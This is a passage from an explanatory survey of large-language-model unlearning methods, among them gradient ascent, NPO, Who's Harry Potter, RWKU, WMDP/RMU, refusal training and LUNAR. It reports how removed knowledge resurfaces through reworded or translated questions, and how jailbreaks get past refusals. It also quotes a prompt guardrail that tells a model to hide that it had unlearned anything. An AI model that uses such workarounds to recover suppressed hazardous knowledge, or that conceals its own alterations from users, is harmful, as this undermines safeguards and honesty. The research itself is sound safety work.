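Yuanshun Yao, Xiaojun Xu and Yang Liu brought back the forget set but changed what it was for. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied a single method to harmful answers, copyrighted text and hallucination (confident false statements). Each forget example is a prompt paired with an answer that the model shouldn't give. The training objective combines three parts:

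$$-\epsilon_1\,\text{loss(unwanted answers)}+\epsilon_2\,\text{loss(random answers)}+\epsilon_3\,\text{KL(normal prompts)}$$

Minimizing the first part is gradient ascent on the unwanted answers. The second part trains the model to respond to the same prompts with unrelated text from elsewhere. In the third, KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's on ordinary prompts. The $\epsilon$ values set the balance between the three parts.

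The introduction to Yao and colleagues' paper describes all the tasks as removing the impact of training samples, but the definition that follows is much looser. Neither the unwanted prompts nor the answers have to come from the training data or be anything the model has seen or written, because they can stand for "a general concept, e.g. harmfulness or hallucination". The forget set is therefore a list of examples of what to avoid. The goal is for the model's answers to differ from the unwanted ones as much as possible, and Yao and colleagues state that this differs from the older goal of matching a retrained model.

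The table gives results for the largest model, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, on prompts held back from unlearning.

| Target | Forget examples | Part of the training data? | Unwanted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Questions with harmful answers | Not required | 51.5% → 3% |
| Copyrighted text | The first *Harry Potter* novel | Yes | 81% → 1% |
| Hallucination | Misleading questions with false answers | Not assumed | 45.5% → 8.5% |

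Instead, the model mostly produced blank space, nonsense or a single repeated character. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that nothing better is possible without examples of good answers. Such output may be good enough for someone who only needs an assistant to stop giving harmful answers.

It would not satisfy the novelist's lawyer, as the *Harry Potter* experiment shows. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on the book to make sure there was something to forget. The same model before fine-tuning was therefore a fair approximation of the retrained reference, although its pre-training may have included the book too. They didn't compare their results with it, and gave the cost of retraining as their reason for having no such comparison. A model that had never been trained on the novel would continue a passage with a plausible but wrong sentence, whereas a string of identical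 characters reveals that the developer did something to this text. The leak rate doesn't distinguish between the two because it is an output-failure score, which counts any failure to give the original answer as forgetting.

Yao and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than forgetting for the hallucination result. The misleading questions came from one dataset and the ordinary questions from another, so the model only had to learn to tell them apart and stop answering the misleading ones, which it could do without forgetting any false information.

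They also claim better "alignment performance" than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's judgments of their answers, in 2% of the computing time. On a model with 1.3 billion weights, plain gradient ascent left 3% of answers to new harmful prompts harmful, compared with 7.5% for RLHF. But an empty answer also counts as harmless, and gradient ascent's answers scored 0.101 on a measure of word variety, compared with 0.876 for RLHF's. The full method, which produced more varied text on that model, left 7% harmful, half a percentage point less than RLHF. The saving in time is impressive, but the comparison is little help in judging which model people would want to use. When Yao and colleagues replaced the random answers with "I can't assist it", a simple form of refusal training, the harmful rate was again 3%.

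Later papers group all this work together. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) covers both Jang's and Yao's methods under the heading of knowledge unlearning, and *OBLIVIATE* (2025) gives copyright, privacy and harmful outputs as three motives for one task.

### The ripple effect

Yao and colleagues wanted the effect to spread to harmful questions outside the forget set, and it did. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024), by Zhexin Zhang and colleagues, calls this spread the ripple effect. A model trained to forget how to commit theft may also forget how to build a bomb, even if its training examples didn't mention bombs. With only 100 training examples, unlearning cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) on new harmful questions from over 70% to under 10%. The researchers suggest that this happens because harmful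 answers share similar phrasing, steps and internal representations in the model.

When unlearning spreads beyond the examples used in training, that generalization helps a developer who wants a safer chatbot, because nobody can list every harmful question. But if the novelist's lawyer asks the company to remove the diary's effect and the model also forgets another writer's diary, the company has caused collateral damage. Anyone who reports that unlearning "generalizes well" therefore needs to specify what it was meant to generalize to.

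### Negative preference optimization

Gradient ascent has a practical defect whatever the objective. It pushes hardest on text that the model has already almost stopped producing. The push on an answer's score, before the score is converted to a probability, is proportional to one minus the answer's probability. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01, that factor grows from 0.1 to 0.99. The weights therefore keep changing until the model writes gibberish in response to any prompt. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this catastrophic collapse.

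Their remedy, NPO, comes from preference training, in which a model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. NPO keeps the worse answer and drops the better one. Its loss, averaged over the forget set, is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right),\qquad r=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{original}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $r$ compares the answer's current probability with its probability in the original model, and $\beta$ is a setting that the developer chooses. The resulting update is gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

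$$W=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{r^{\beta}+1}$$

At the start, $r=1$ and $W=1$, so NPO and ascent push equally hard. In the example above, with $\beta=1$, $W$ falls to about 0.02 once the probability has dropped from 0.9 to 0.01, so NPO's push is about 0.02, compared with 0.99 for ascent. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $W$ stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance the model's weights move from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

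They tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors, with a model trained on all of them. TOFU again uses a retrained model as the reference, applying a statistical test to compare the altered model with one that never saw the authors to be forgotten. When 1% of the authors had to be forgotten, ascent came closest to that reference after six steps, then deteriorated quickly. With 10% to forget, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set passed the test while keeping most of the model's general ability. Passing means that the test found no clear difference between the two models, which is weaker than showing there is none.

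NPO clearly improves stability, but its loss is still lowest when the answer's probability is zero. Zhang and colleagues say they want a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the forget set, yet the formula includes no term for such a model. For the novelist's birthplace, NPO slows the fall from 90%, but nothing in the loss makes the probability stop at 40%. If it ends up near there, that is because of the settings and the retain-set training.

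### When the answer comes back reworded

Both methods lower the probability of particular wordings. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so the probability removed from one answer goes to others.

Suppose the novelist's model answers the birthplace question with one exact sentence from the diary 60% of the time, names the right town in other words 30% of the time, and gives a wrong town the remaining 10%. The company suppresses the diary's sentence until its probability is 1%. If the other answers keep their relative proportions, correct answers in other words rise to about 74% and wrong answers to about 25%. The model still names the right town about 75% of the time, down from 90%.

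Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, observed this in practice and named it the squeezing effect. One TOFU question asks which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author, usually writes in. The original answer is a full sentence saying that she uses English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the model still gave the language, answering "She mainly writes in English", even though the probability of the original sentence had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and a measure of shared wording from 1.00 to 0.20.

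That example is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model with no information about her might well answer English too. Their broader experiment is more convincing. They collected alternative answers from the original model, sorted them by probability, and tracked them through training. Gradient ascent and NPO both initially raised the probability of the most likely alternatives, which were also the closest in meaning to the original answers. This effect lasted under NPO but disappeared under gradient ascent as the model broke down. Another language model, used as a judge, also rated NPO's answers as considerably closer in meaning to the originals than a retrained model's answers were.

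Yao and colleagues had seen something similar with harmful answers. After 200 batches of gradient ascent, the loss on the stored answers had risen to about 60, which made those exact answers extremely improbable, but the model still gave other harmful answers.

Rewording the question can also bring an answer back. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared nine ways of rewording English questions to models that had undergone unlearning with SimNPO, a variant of NPO. In all three model families, the correct answer was most accessible when the question was rephrased with a modal verb, such as "can" or "might", but this was also true before unlearning.

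Whether the unlearning failed depends on what the company promised. If it promised only that the model would stop reciting the diary's sentences, a paraphrase is a success, and Jang and colleagues' extraction measure would correctly score it as one. If it promised to remove all knowledge of the novelist, 75% is an obvious failure. A paraphrase is also a failure when the aim is to remove harmful instructions, because a reworded recipe works as well as the original. The lawyer objects only that the model names the town 35 percentage points more often than the retrained reference does.

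Li and colleagues propose suppressing the model's most confident answers along with the target. On TOFU, with 10% of the authors to be forgotten, the better version of the method raised an overall score from 0.58 to 0.61 for their smallest model and from 0.63 to 0.64 for their largest. The corresponding retrained models scored 0.64 and 0.65. The method suits a developer who wants to remove a fact however it is worded. It could easily go too far for the lawyer, because the model would have learned some of the suppressed answers from the newspapers alone.

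## Removing knowledge of people, books and dangerous subjects, 2023–2026

Gradient ascent and NPO make a model less likely to write a chosen text, but neither determines what it writes instead. In October 2023, Eldan and Russinovich at Microsoft addressed this by training Llama 2 on substitute text in *Who's Harry Potter?*, which tried to remove the model's knowledge of the Harry Potter novels. Other researchers later tried to remove knowledge of people, and then of entire fields of science.

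### Substitute text for Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich described their aim in the older terms, as approximating the model that Meta would have produced by training without the books. Pre-training had taken more than 184,000 hours of processor time, and their procedure took about one hour.

They found gradient ascent unpromising for this job for two reasons. First, it can damage general language ability. When Harry Potter introduces himself, making "Harry" less likely after "My name is" mostly damages what the model has learned about introductions. Second, it can replace one correct answer with another. If training makes "Ron" unlikely enough after "Harry Potter's two best friends are", "Hermione" becomes the most likely next word.

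For every token in the books, they needed the token that a model not trained on the books would predict. They had no such model, so they combined two ways of estimating its predictions.

One was to train a copy of the model further on the books. This reinforced copy produces Harry Potter material with hardly any prompting, completing "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione. Tokens that score higher in the copy than in the original are probably specific to the books, so the program marks them down:

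$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{original}}-\alpha\,\max\!\big(0,\;v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{original}}\big)$$

Here $v$ is the list of scores a model gives to all possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities, and $\alpha$ was 5. If "Ron" scores 10 in the original and 11 in the copy, while "someone" scores 8 in both, "Ron" drops to 5 and "someone" becomes the top prediction. The method fails where the original already scores "Ron" so high that more training barely changes the score.

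For the other estimate, GPT-4 picked out about 1,500 names and expressions peculiar to the books and suggested a generic substitute for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". The program makes these substitutions in a passage, runs the original model on the result, and records its predictions. Those predictions then become the training targets for the unaltered passage, so the model learns to continue a sentence about Harry Potter as it would have continued one about somebody called Jon. (Left alone, this would teach it that a boy called Harry introduces himself as Jon. The researchers therefore ignored repeat appearances of a name within a passage.)

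Fine-tuning on the combined targets took roughly 150 steps. Eldan and Russinovich wrote 300 prompts with GPT-4's help and scored the completions for familiarity with the books, giving a detail unique to the books five times the weight of a typical theme. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007 after 120 steps. The probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero, while the probability of "the" rose from 9% to 57%. On seven general tests, no score fell by more than 2.6 percentage points.

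Eldan and Russinovich didn't compare the model with one trained without the books, and some of its answers suggest that it would have done badly in that comparison. Asked who Harry Potter is, it called him "a British actor, writer, and director". A model trained on newspapers and Wikipedia but not the novels would surely know that he is a fictional character. They accept that their method may also erase knowledge of the Wikipedia article, and call this an unwanted side effect. Yet they describe it as a leak when the altered model lists Hogwarts among famous fictional schools. They say that all the leaks were Wikipedia-level knowledge, which the model should have kept under their stated aim.

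The forget set also suggests that the goal was to remove the whole subject, rather than only the books' effect on the model. It held 2.1 million tokens from the books and another million of synthetic blog posts, discussions and encyclopedia-style entries about them. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes the target as Harry Potter content wherever the model learned it, including blogs and news articles. This objective differs from the one in the original paper and fits the experiment better. Even by that standard, the removal was incomplete. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the model readily gave facts about the books when asked in Russian.

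### Closer to editing than to deletion

Knowledge editing means replacing a specific fact or association with another, for instance when a country gets a new prime minister. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists it as an unlearning technique, and *Who's Harry Potter?* shows how editing and unlearning can merge. Eldan and Russinovich say the goal is to forget the link between Harry Potter and magic, not Harry Potter himself. They considered giving "Harry" the internal representation of "Jon", but rejected the idea because a user could make the same swap in the prompt and translate the answer back. Instead, they trained the model on other continuations to break the link.

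The Harry Potter procedure trains new associations into the model's existing weights. It does not subtract what the books contributed to those weights, whereas Cao and Yang's systems subtracted a record's contribution from a stored sum.

Liu and colleagues distinguish unlearning from editing partly because unlearning creates no new mapping from questions to answers. They also warn that substitutions such as "Skyball" may blur the line between hallucination and a legitimate response. By their distinction, *Who's Harry Potter?* is mostly editing, but it is an odd kind. Editing normally involves choosing a new fact and checking that the model states it. Here nobody chose the British actor, and many of the substitute tokens are words like "the" and "her".

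An edit can leave a model further from the retrained reference than it was before. Suppose the company trains its model to name the wrong birthplace for the novelist, and the model now does so 95% of the time. The diary's fact has disappeared from most answers, but the retrained reference would name the right town 40% of the time, and the edited model now confidently gives people false information about the lawyer's client.

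### People as targets

Eldan and Russinovich had the books they wanted a model to forget, but someone who wants a model to forget a famous person usually has no list of the documents from which it learned about her. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this situation, with 200 famous people as targets. The developer gets the original model and a person's name with a brief description, but no forget set or retain set.

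Jin and colleagues argue that unlearning without the original training text is more realistic, because training on private or copyrighted text to remove it risks exposing that text again, and because the training data of most open models isn't available.

Existing methods still need text to train on, so the researchers had the original model write about each person and used the output as the forget set. This text was never part of the training data, so retraining without it would change nothing. The researchers aim for entity removal and compare the changed model with the original.

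The model's own text worked surprisingly well as a substitute. With gradient ascent on all the weights of Llama 3 8B, the score on questions about the targets fell from 79.6 to 41.9 using the model's own text and to 41.4 using Wikipedia's. The score on neighboring knowledge fell from 90.7 to 79.0 with the model's own text and to 68.1 with Wikipedia's. Jin and colleagues suggest that a Wikipedia page contains a lot of irrelevant information, whereas the model's own text matches what the model has stored. Both scores measure how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the reply, so any failure to answer counts as forgetting.

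RWKU has 13,131 questions about the targets. They include fill-in-the-blank sentences, ordinary questions, and nine kinds of adversarial prompt, such as asking in another language or asking which person fits a description. RWKU includes only target questions that Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. Another 11,379 questions test neighboring knowledge, which the model should keep.

### Where Stephen King ends

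An example from Jin and colleagues suggests that forgetting a person does not have clear boundaries, although they chose people as targets partly because they thought it would. If the target is Stephen King, they say, the model should forget who wrote *The Shining* but still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

Yoon and colleagues list discussion of the film adaptations among the things a request to forget King might cover. On that reading, a model that can no longer identify the actor who played Torrance has forgotten what it should, but the loss counts as collateral damage in RWKU.

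RWKU finds neighboring knowledge by following the links on a person's Wikipedia page, then filtering the results by popularity and with GPT-4. Wikipedia's editors and GPT-4 therefore largely determine which facts count as knowledge about King and which count as neighboring knowledge. Any benchmark has to draw this line somehow, but drawing it elsewhere would give the same model a different score.

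Single facts have the same problem. Suppose someone asks a developer to make a model forget that Paris is the capital of France. The model may still know that the French president and parliament have their seats in Paris, and anyone can work out the capital from that. Removing those facts too would delete knowledge that nobody asked to remove, and they imply other facts in turn. Liu and colleagues call the set of questions that a removal should affect its "unlearning scope", and note that drawing the boundary means deciding when facts logically imply one another.

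Deleting training influence avoids this decision, at least in principle, because the changed model has to match a reference model retrained on the remaining data, whether or not that model gets the capital right. With entity removal, someone has to choose the scope before anyone can judge whether the removal worked.

### The cost of teaching false facts

Replacing a fact makes the problem of implications worse. If a model is trained to say that Lyon is the capital, it is unclear whether it should also say that the president lives there. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, studied methods that train a model on invented facts about the person it should forget. They compared these methods with suppression and refusal training on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using RWKU's targets. The objective was entity removal, measured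 against each model before training.

Their main measure, retain cost, is the accuracy lost on questions the model should still answer, divided by the accuracy lost on the targets. A value of 0.5 means the model loses half a point of accuracy on those questions for each point it loses on the targets. In the table, DPO is the two-sided preference training from which NPO derives, and AltPO is a variant that favors alternative answers.

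| Method | Llama 3: accuracy on targets | Llama 3: accuracy on the rest | Retain cost, Llama 3 | Retain cost, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.3% | 92.1% | | |
| Gradient ascent | 46.8% | 79.3% | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| NPO | 35.1% | 73.1% | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Refusal training | 51.7% | 74.1% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| DPO toward refusals | 45.2% | 68.9% | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| DPO toward invented facts | 36.8% | 41.0% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
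| Fine-tuning on invented facts | 62.4% | 53.2% | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| AltPO (invented answers) | 28.1% | 52.8% | 0.61 | 0.71 |

Plain fine-tuning on invented facts did more damage to the rest of the model's knowledge than to the target. AltPO is a less clear case, because its ratio of damage to forgetting on Llama 3 was only slightly higher than that of DPO toward refusals, and it forgot far more. A single ratio is also a rough way to compare methods that forget different amounts, since the last few points of forgetting may do more damage than the first few. Wybitul and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring damage at a fixed amount of forgetting.

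Ye and colleagues trace part of the damage to contradictions in the invented text. One passage may give King's birthplace as Beijing and another as Tokyo. Passages can also contradict each other indirectly, as when one changes his father and another his grandfather, leaving him with an impossible family tree. The researchers computed the weight change that each passage would cause on its own, then compared the changes in pairs. The changes pointed in opposing directions for nearly half of the pairs of invented passages, compared with fewer than 10% of the pairs of true ones.

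They then built a consistent false biography for each person. A language model extracted facts such as birthplace, education and family, replaced them with false ones that fitted together, and wrote 500 passages from the new profile. A program discarded any passage that departed from the profile. Accuracy on the targets was 37.6% after training on this text, compared with 48.8% after training on the inconsistent text. Mixing the two kinds of text didn't help, as accuracy was still 50.9% when 90% of the passages were consistent.

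Accuracy on the rest hardly changed, at 56.6% compared with 57.2%, so consistency increased forgetting while doing about the same damage. If the model started from the accuracies in the table, the retain cost fell from about 0.80 to 0.65, still more than twice that of gradient ascent. Contradictions explain some of the retain cost of false facts, but probably not most of it.

The other problem is that a model trained to state falsehoods about one person may start to state them about other things. Ye and colleagues tested this with HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark. Llama 3 avoided hallucination 70.8% of the time before training, about 66% after either suppression method, and between 38% and 45% after training on invented facts. The pattern was less clear on Mistral, where plain fine-tuning on invented facts reduced the score from 81.9% to 70.6% and DPO toward refusals reduced it to 71.5%.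 Refusal training raised the score on Llama 3, but the researchers attribute that to the benchmark giving higher scores to models that decline too often.

The paper names *Who's Harry Potter?* among the methods that can generate conflicting substitutes, but doesn't test it.

### Dangerous subjects: WMDP and RMU

Unlearning has also been aimed at hazardous knowledge, which isn't defined by a particular book or person. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that couldn't help someone build a weapon, even if a jailbreak got past its refusals. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, so guessing gives 25%.

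The questions are called a "proxy" because publishing truly dangerous ones would itself be dangerous. Specialists wrote questions about knowledge close to the dangerous kind, at least two experts checked each one, and the team removed anything it considered sensitive. The team applied unlearning only to biology and cybersecurity because it wasn't sure that the benefit of removing chemistry knowledge would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

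The forget set was biology papers and passages from the code-hosting site GitHub. Li and colleagues wanted the model to lose knowledge of a whole subject from limited samples, so they didn't need it to have trained on these texts before, and they didn't train it on the benchmark's questions. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

The method acts on activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes a token. Each layer works from the activations of the layer before, so if one layer's output is useless, the later layers have little to go on. In the form known as RMU, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, training pushes the activations for hazardous text toward a random direction and holds the activations for ordinary text where they were. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct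 Language Functions*, give the loss as

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|M_{\text{new}}(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\big\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_R}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|M_{\text{new}}(t)-M_{\text{original}}(t)\big\|^2$$

$M(t)$ is the activation for token $t$ at a chosen layer, $D_F$ and $D_R$ are the forget and retain sets, and $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction fixed throughout training. The number $c$ sets how far training pushes the activation, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain set.

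Li and colleagues also published a version called CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning), which uses a meaningful direction instead of a random one. They gave the original model the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", each followed by a subject. They subtracted the activations for the expert prompt from those for the novice prompt, then pushed the activations for hazardous text in the direction of the difference. The table gives results for CUT and two older methods.

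| Model and method | Cybersecurity | Biosecurity | Conversation (MT-Bench) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, before | 42.9% | 65.5% | 7.33 | 58.5% |
| Yao and colleagues' method | 38.2% | 59.5% | 1.00 | 45.2% |
| SCRUB | 38.4% | 45.2% | 7.09 | 53.7% |
| CUT | 24.9% | 29.3% | 7.20 | 57.0% |
| Yi 34B, before | 45.8% | 76.3% | 7.65 | 72.9% |
| CUT | 29.2% | 30.9% | 7.11 | 69.0% |

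CUT brought the accuracy close to guessing while reducing general performance only slightly on average. But the losses were concentrated in subjects close to the removed material. Zephyr kept most of its accuracy in college biology and college computer science but lost much of it in introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues had meant to remove only expert knowledge, so this is the Stephen King problem again, this time affecting knowledge that medical students and network administrators need. Li and colleagues suggest that a provider could give approved professionals the unaltered model.

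Yao's and Kurmanji's teams had built their methods for other objectives, so the poor results on WMDP show only that these methods, as Li and colleagues implemented them, don't suit the objective of removing dangerous knowledge.

RMU is a form of representation obfuscation, which means distorting a model's activations on a subject so that its answers become unreliable. The random direction toward which RMU pushes activations doesn't estimate how a model without training in virology would process a virology paper. Such a model would still process the grammar and ordinary words normally. This difference may not matter to someone who only wants to withhold dangerous help, provided the knowledge can't be recovered. Li and colleagues could recover little of it with simple classifiers trained on the activations, though other researchers have since used harder tests.

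RMU is still a standard baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that its new method lowers WMDP accuracy more than RMU does and preserves slightly more general knowledge. The tests used Zephyr 7B and the smaller Phi-1.5B, both old and weak models by 2026 standards.

### Influence and capability

Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unlearning target. Removing data influence undoes the effect of particular training data, which they say is often crucial for protecting intellectual property. Removing a capability makes a model unable to perform a kind of task, regardless of which data it learned the task from, and they consider this more practical for safety.

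A developer can remove the influence of training data without removing a capability, or remove the capability without removing all of the influence. Suppose the novelist's model learned to imitate her private voice from both the diary and published letters in the retain set. Removing the diary's influence would leave that skill in place, so a developer who wants the skill gone has to address other sources too. RMU, meanwhile, might remove a model's ability to answer questions about virology but leave a habit of phrasing that the model picked up from the same papers as its virology knowledge.

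The tests differ as well. If a model retrained without the forget set would still be 60% accurate, unlearning that lowers accuracy to chance is an error when the goal is to remove the data's influence, but a success when the goal is to remove a capability.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless put both into one definition, which asks for the elimination of a target's influence and the removal of the associated capabilities. They also give a common formula for the training:

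$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f\mid x;\theta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

The loss $\ell$ is low when the model gives the listed response. On the retain set $D_r$, the listed response is the normal answer $y$, and $\lambda$ sets how much this part counts. On the forget set $D_f$, the listed response is $y_f$, whatever the developer wants the model to produce instead. If $y_f$ is "Skyball", the formula describes *Who's Harry Potter?*, and if it is "I don't know", the formula describes refusal training. The retrained reference doesn't appear in the formula. As in Yao and colleagues' 2023 definition, the forget set need not come from the training data. Two papers can therefore follow the same formula and pursue different objectives.

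### Dangerous knowledge and toxic language

Atil and colleagues tested whether the same training objective could be used both to remove dangerous knowledge and to reduce toxic language in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They used WMDP's biology and cybersecurity data for the first purpose and a collection of toxic sentences for the second. Both used Wikitext as the retain set, and they compared the results with the unaltered models.

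A modified version of RMU for removing dangerous knowledge adjusts only the direction of the activations, not their length, and learns the balance between forgetting and retaining during training. The same objective reduced toxicity by only 2–3% when applied to toxic language.

So they designed another method. For each of several layers, they trained a simple classifier to tell toxic text from harmless text by its activations. Each classifier gives a direction in its layer associated with toxicity. Training then pushes the activations for toxic text at nine layers until they are at right angles to those directions. This reduced toxicity by 6–24%, depending on the model.

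The summary score multiplies a measure of forgetting by a measure of remaining general knowledge, each running from 0 to 1. An unaltered model scores about 0.3 on dangerous knowledge because it already gets some of those questions wrong.

| Model | Knowledge: before | Knowledge: RMU | Knowledge: new objective | Toxicity: before | Toxicity: RMU | Toxicity: new objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
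| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Under the formula, Llama's score of zero suggests that the new knowledge objective reduced the model's general knowledge to the level of random guessing. RMU barely changed the score on dangerous knowledge either, except on Mistral, the model from which Zephyr was fine-tuned. RMU's settings may not transfer well to other model families.

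This weakens the central comparison a little. If RMU often fails at the job it was built for, its failure on toxicity isn't strong evidence that toxicity is a different kind of problem. The classifiers provide better evidence. The direction associated with toxicity changed so much from layer to layer that most pairs of layers had a similarity below 0.5 (1 means identical), and changing only one or two layers did almost nothing. But RMU works on a single layer, so the new objective may have succeeded largely because it covers nine. Atil and colleagues didn't test the toxicity objective on dangerous knowledge, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

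Their recommendation, to choose the training objective according to what the model should lose, seems sensible anyway.

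## Refusing and blocking queries, 2023–2026

The last of the four requests about the novelist was to give no answers about her at all. A company can do this by training the model to decline or by blocking questions about her with other software. Researchers call both methods unlearning, but Yoon and colleagues separate them because only refusal training changes the model's weights.

Before a question reaches the model, the company's software may check it or add instructions to it. The model then converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the embeddings through its layers. The software may also check the finished answer. Refusal training alters the layers, while blocking methods act at one of the other stages.

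### "I don't know" training

The developer collects questions about the target, pairs each one with a reply such as "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on the pairs in the ordinary way. As that reply becomes more probable, the other replies become less probable, including the original answer. A common variant uses DPO to make the model prefer the refusal to the original answer.

The objective in refusal training depends on the model's replies, not on the information the model retains, so Yoon and colleagues class it as a way of aligning a model with a policy. Refusal training also doesn't always stop the model from answering. In Ye and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, it suppressed fewer answers than NPO did.

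### LUNAR's redirected activations

Trained refusals can also fit the question poorly. In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked a DPO-trained model for the date of a contract between two invented companies, and it replied "I'm not sure what you're asking." They got refusals that fit the question by using behavior that chat models already have. These models decline dangerous requests and often say they don't know when asked about an imaginary country.

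LUNAR runs a set of such questions through the model and averages the activations at one middle layer. It does the same with questions from the forget set, then takes the difference:

$$r=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{ref}}}\big[a_{\text{original}}(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\big[a_{\text{original}}(x)\big]$$

Here $a(x)$ is the layer's activation for question $x$, and $D_{\text{ref}}$ is the set of questions the model already declines. Training then shifts the forget questions by this difference and holds the retain set in place. *TULIP* (2026) gives the loss as

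$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\big\|a_{\text{new}}(x)-a_{\text{original}}(x)-c\,r\big\|+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\big\|a_{\text{new}}(x)-a_{\text{original}}(x)\big\|$$

where $c$ sets the size of the shift. The later layers haven't changed, so they respond to the shifted activations with a refusal. RMU's loss looks similar, but its direction is random instead of one that leads to a refusal.

The basic version changes only one weight matrix. The developer chooses the layer by looking for replies that resemble "I don't have access to this information" and don't mention danger or ethics, since those would be odd reasons for withholding a contract date.

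Shen and colleagues scored each method by its distance from an ideal model, so lower scores are better. The ideal model's answers share no words with the forgotten answers and contain all the words of the retained ones. On questions about invented contracts, with Llama 2 7B, LUNAR scored 7.8, DPO 22.8, NPO 39.8 and gradient ascent 52.4. A model retrained without the forgotten contracts scored 34.1.

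LUNAR therefore beat the retrained reference by a wide margin, which would be impossible if the score measured closeness to that reference. Shen and colleagues describe their goal as imitating a retrained model that openly says it can't answer. But when they asked their own retrained model for the contract date, it made one up, which they list as a hallucination. LUNAR replied that it could not determine the date. Most users would prefer LUNAR's answer, but it doesn't match the retrained model's behavior.

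### Unlearning inside the prompt

*In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2023) presents a method meant to match a retrained model without changing the weights. It uses in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model to label film reviews as positive or negative, and the author of one positive review asks the company to delete it. The software puts that review at the start of the prompt with the label "negative", adds two to six other reviews with their correct labels, and ends with the review the user wants labelled. The false label makes the model less confident about the deleted review, ideally only as confident as a model that never trained on it. The correct examples keep its confidence from falling too far. With only two of them, it did fall too far, and an auditor could detect the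 deleted review more easily than if the company had done nothing.

Pawelczyk and colleagues ran the audit with a membership inference attack, set to misidentify 1% of never-trained examples as training data. At that setting, random guessing would also identify 1% of the deleted examples. On a language model with 1.1 billion weights, the prompt method leaked less than gradient ascent in 14 of 16 comparisons. Gradient ascent was more accurate on new examples when there were few deletions, but its accuracy fell sharply at 20 deletions.

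The method did less well on question answering, where there was little leakage to begin with. After 10 deletions, the share of deleted examples that the audit detected fell from 2.47% to 1.40%, and accuracy fell from 72.2% to 60.3%.

In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) object that teaching a model to give wrong outputs isn't true forgetting. This objection is a little unfair, since the false label is meant to lower the model's confidence and the audit checks whether it has fallen by the right amount. A more awkward problem is that the company must keep the record it promised to delete and put it in the prompt. Larger deletion requests also need longer prompts, and Pawelczyk and colleagues consider large requests infeasible with the current design. They present the method as a temporary fix until the company can update or retrain the model.

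### Instructions and filters

A simpler approach is to tell the model to behave as if it had forgotten. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) put an instruction before each question to answer as though the model had never heard of Harry Potter and not to mention that it had unlearned anything. This halved Llama 2 7B's familiarity score on Eldan and Russinovich's test, but the result was still worse than after 20 steps of Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuning. GPT-4 with the same instruction scored better than every fine-tuned model, presumably because it follows instructions better. The instruction also lowered Llama's accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, from 57.7% to 18.9%, compared with 55.7% after fine-tuning.

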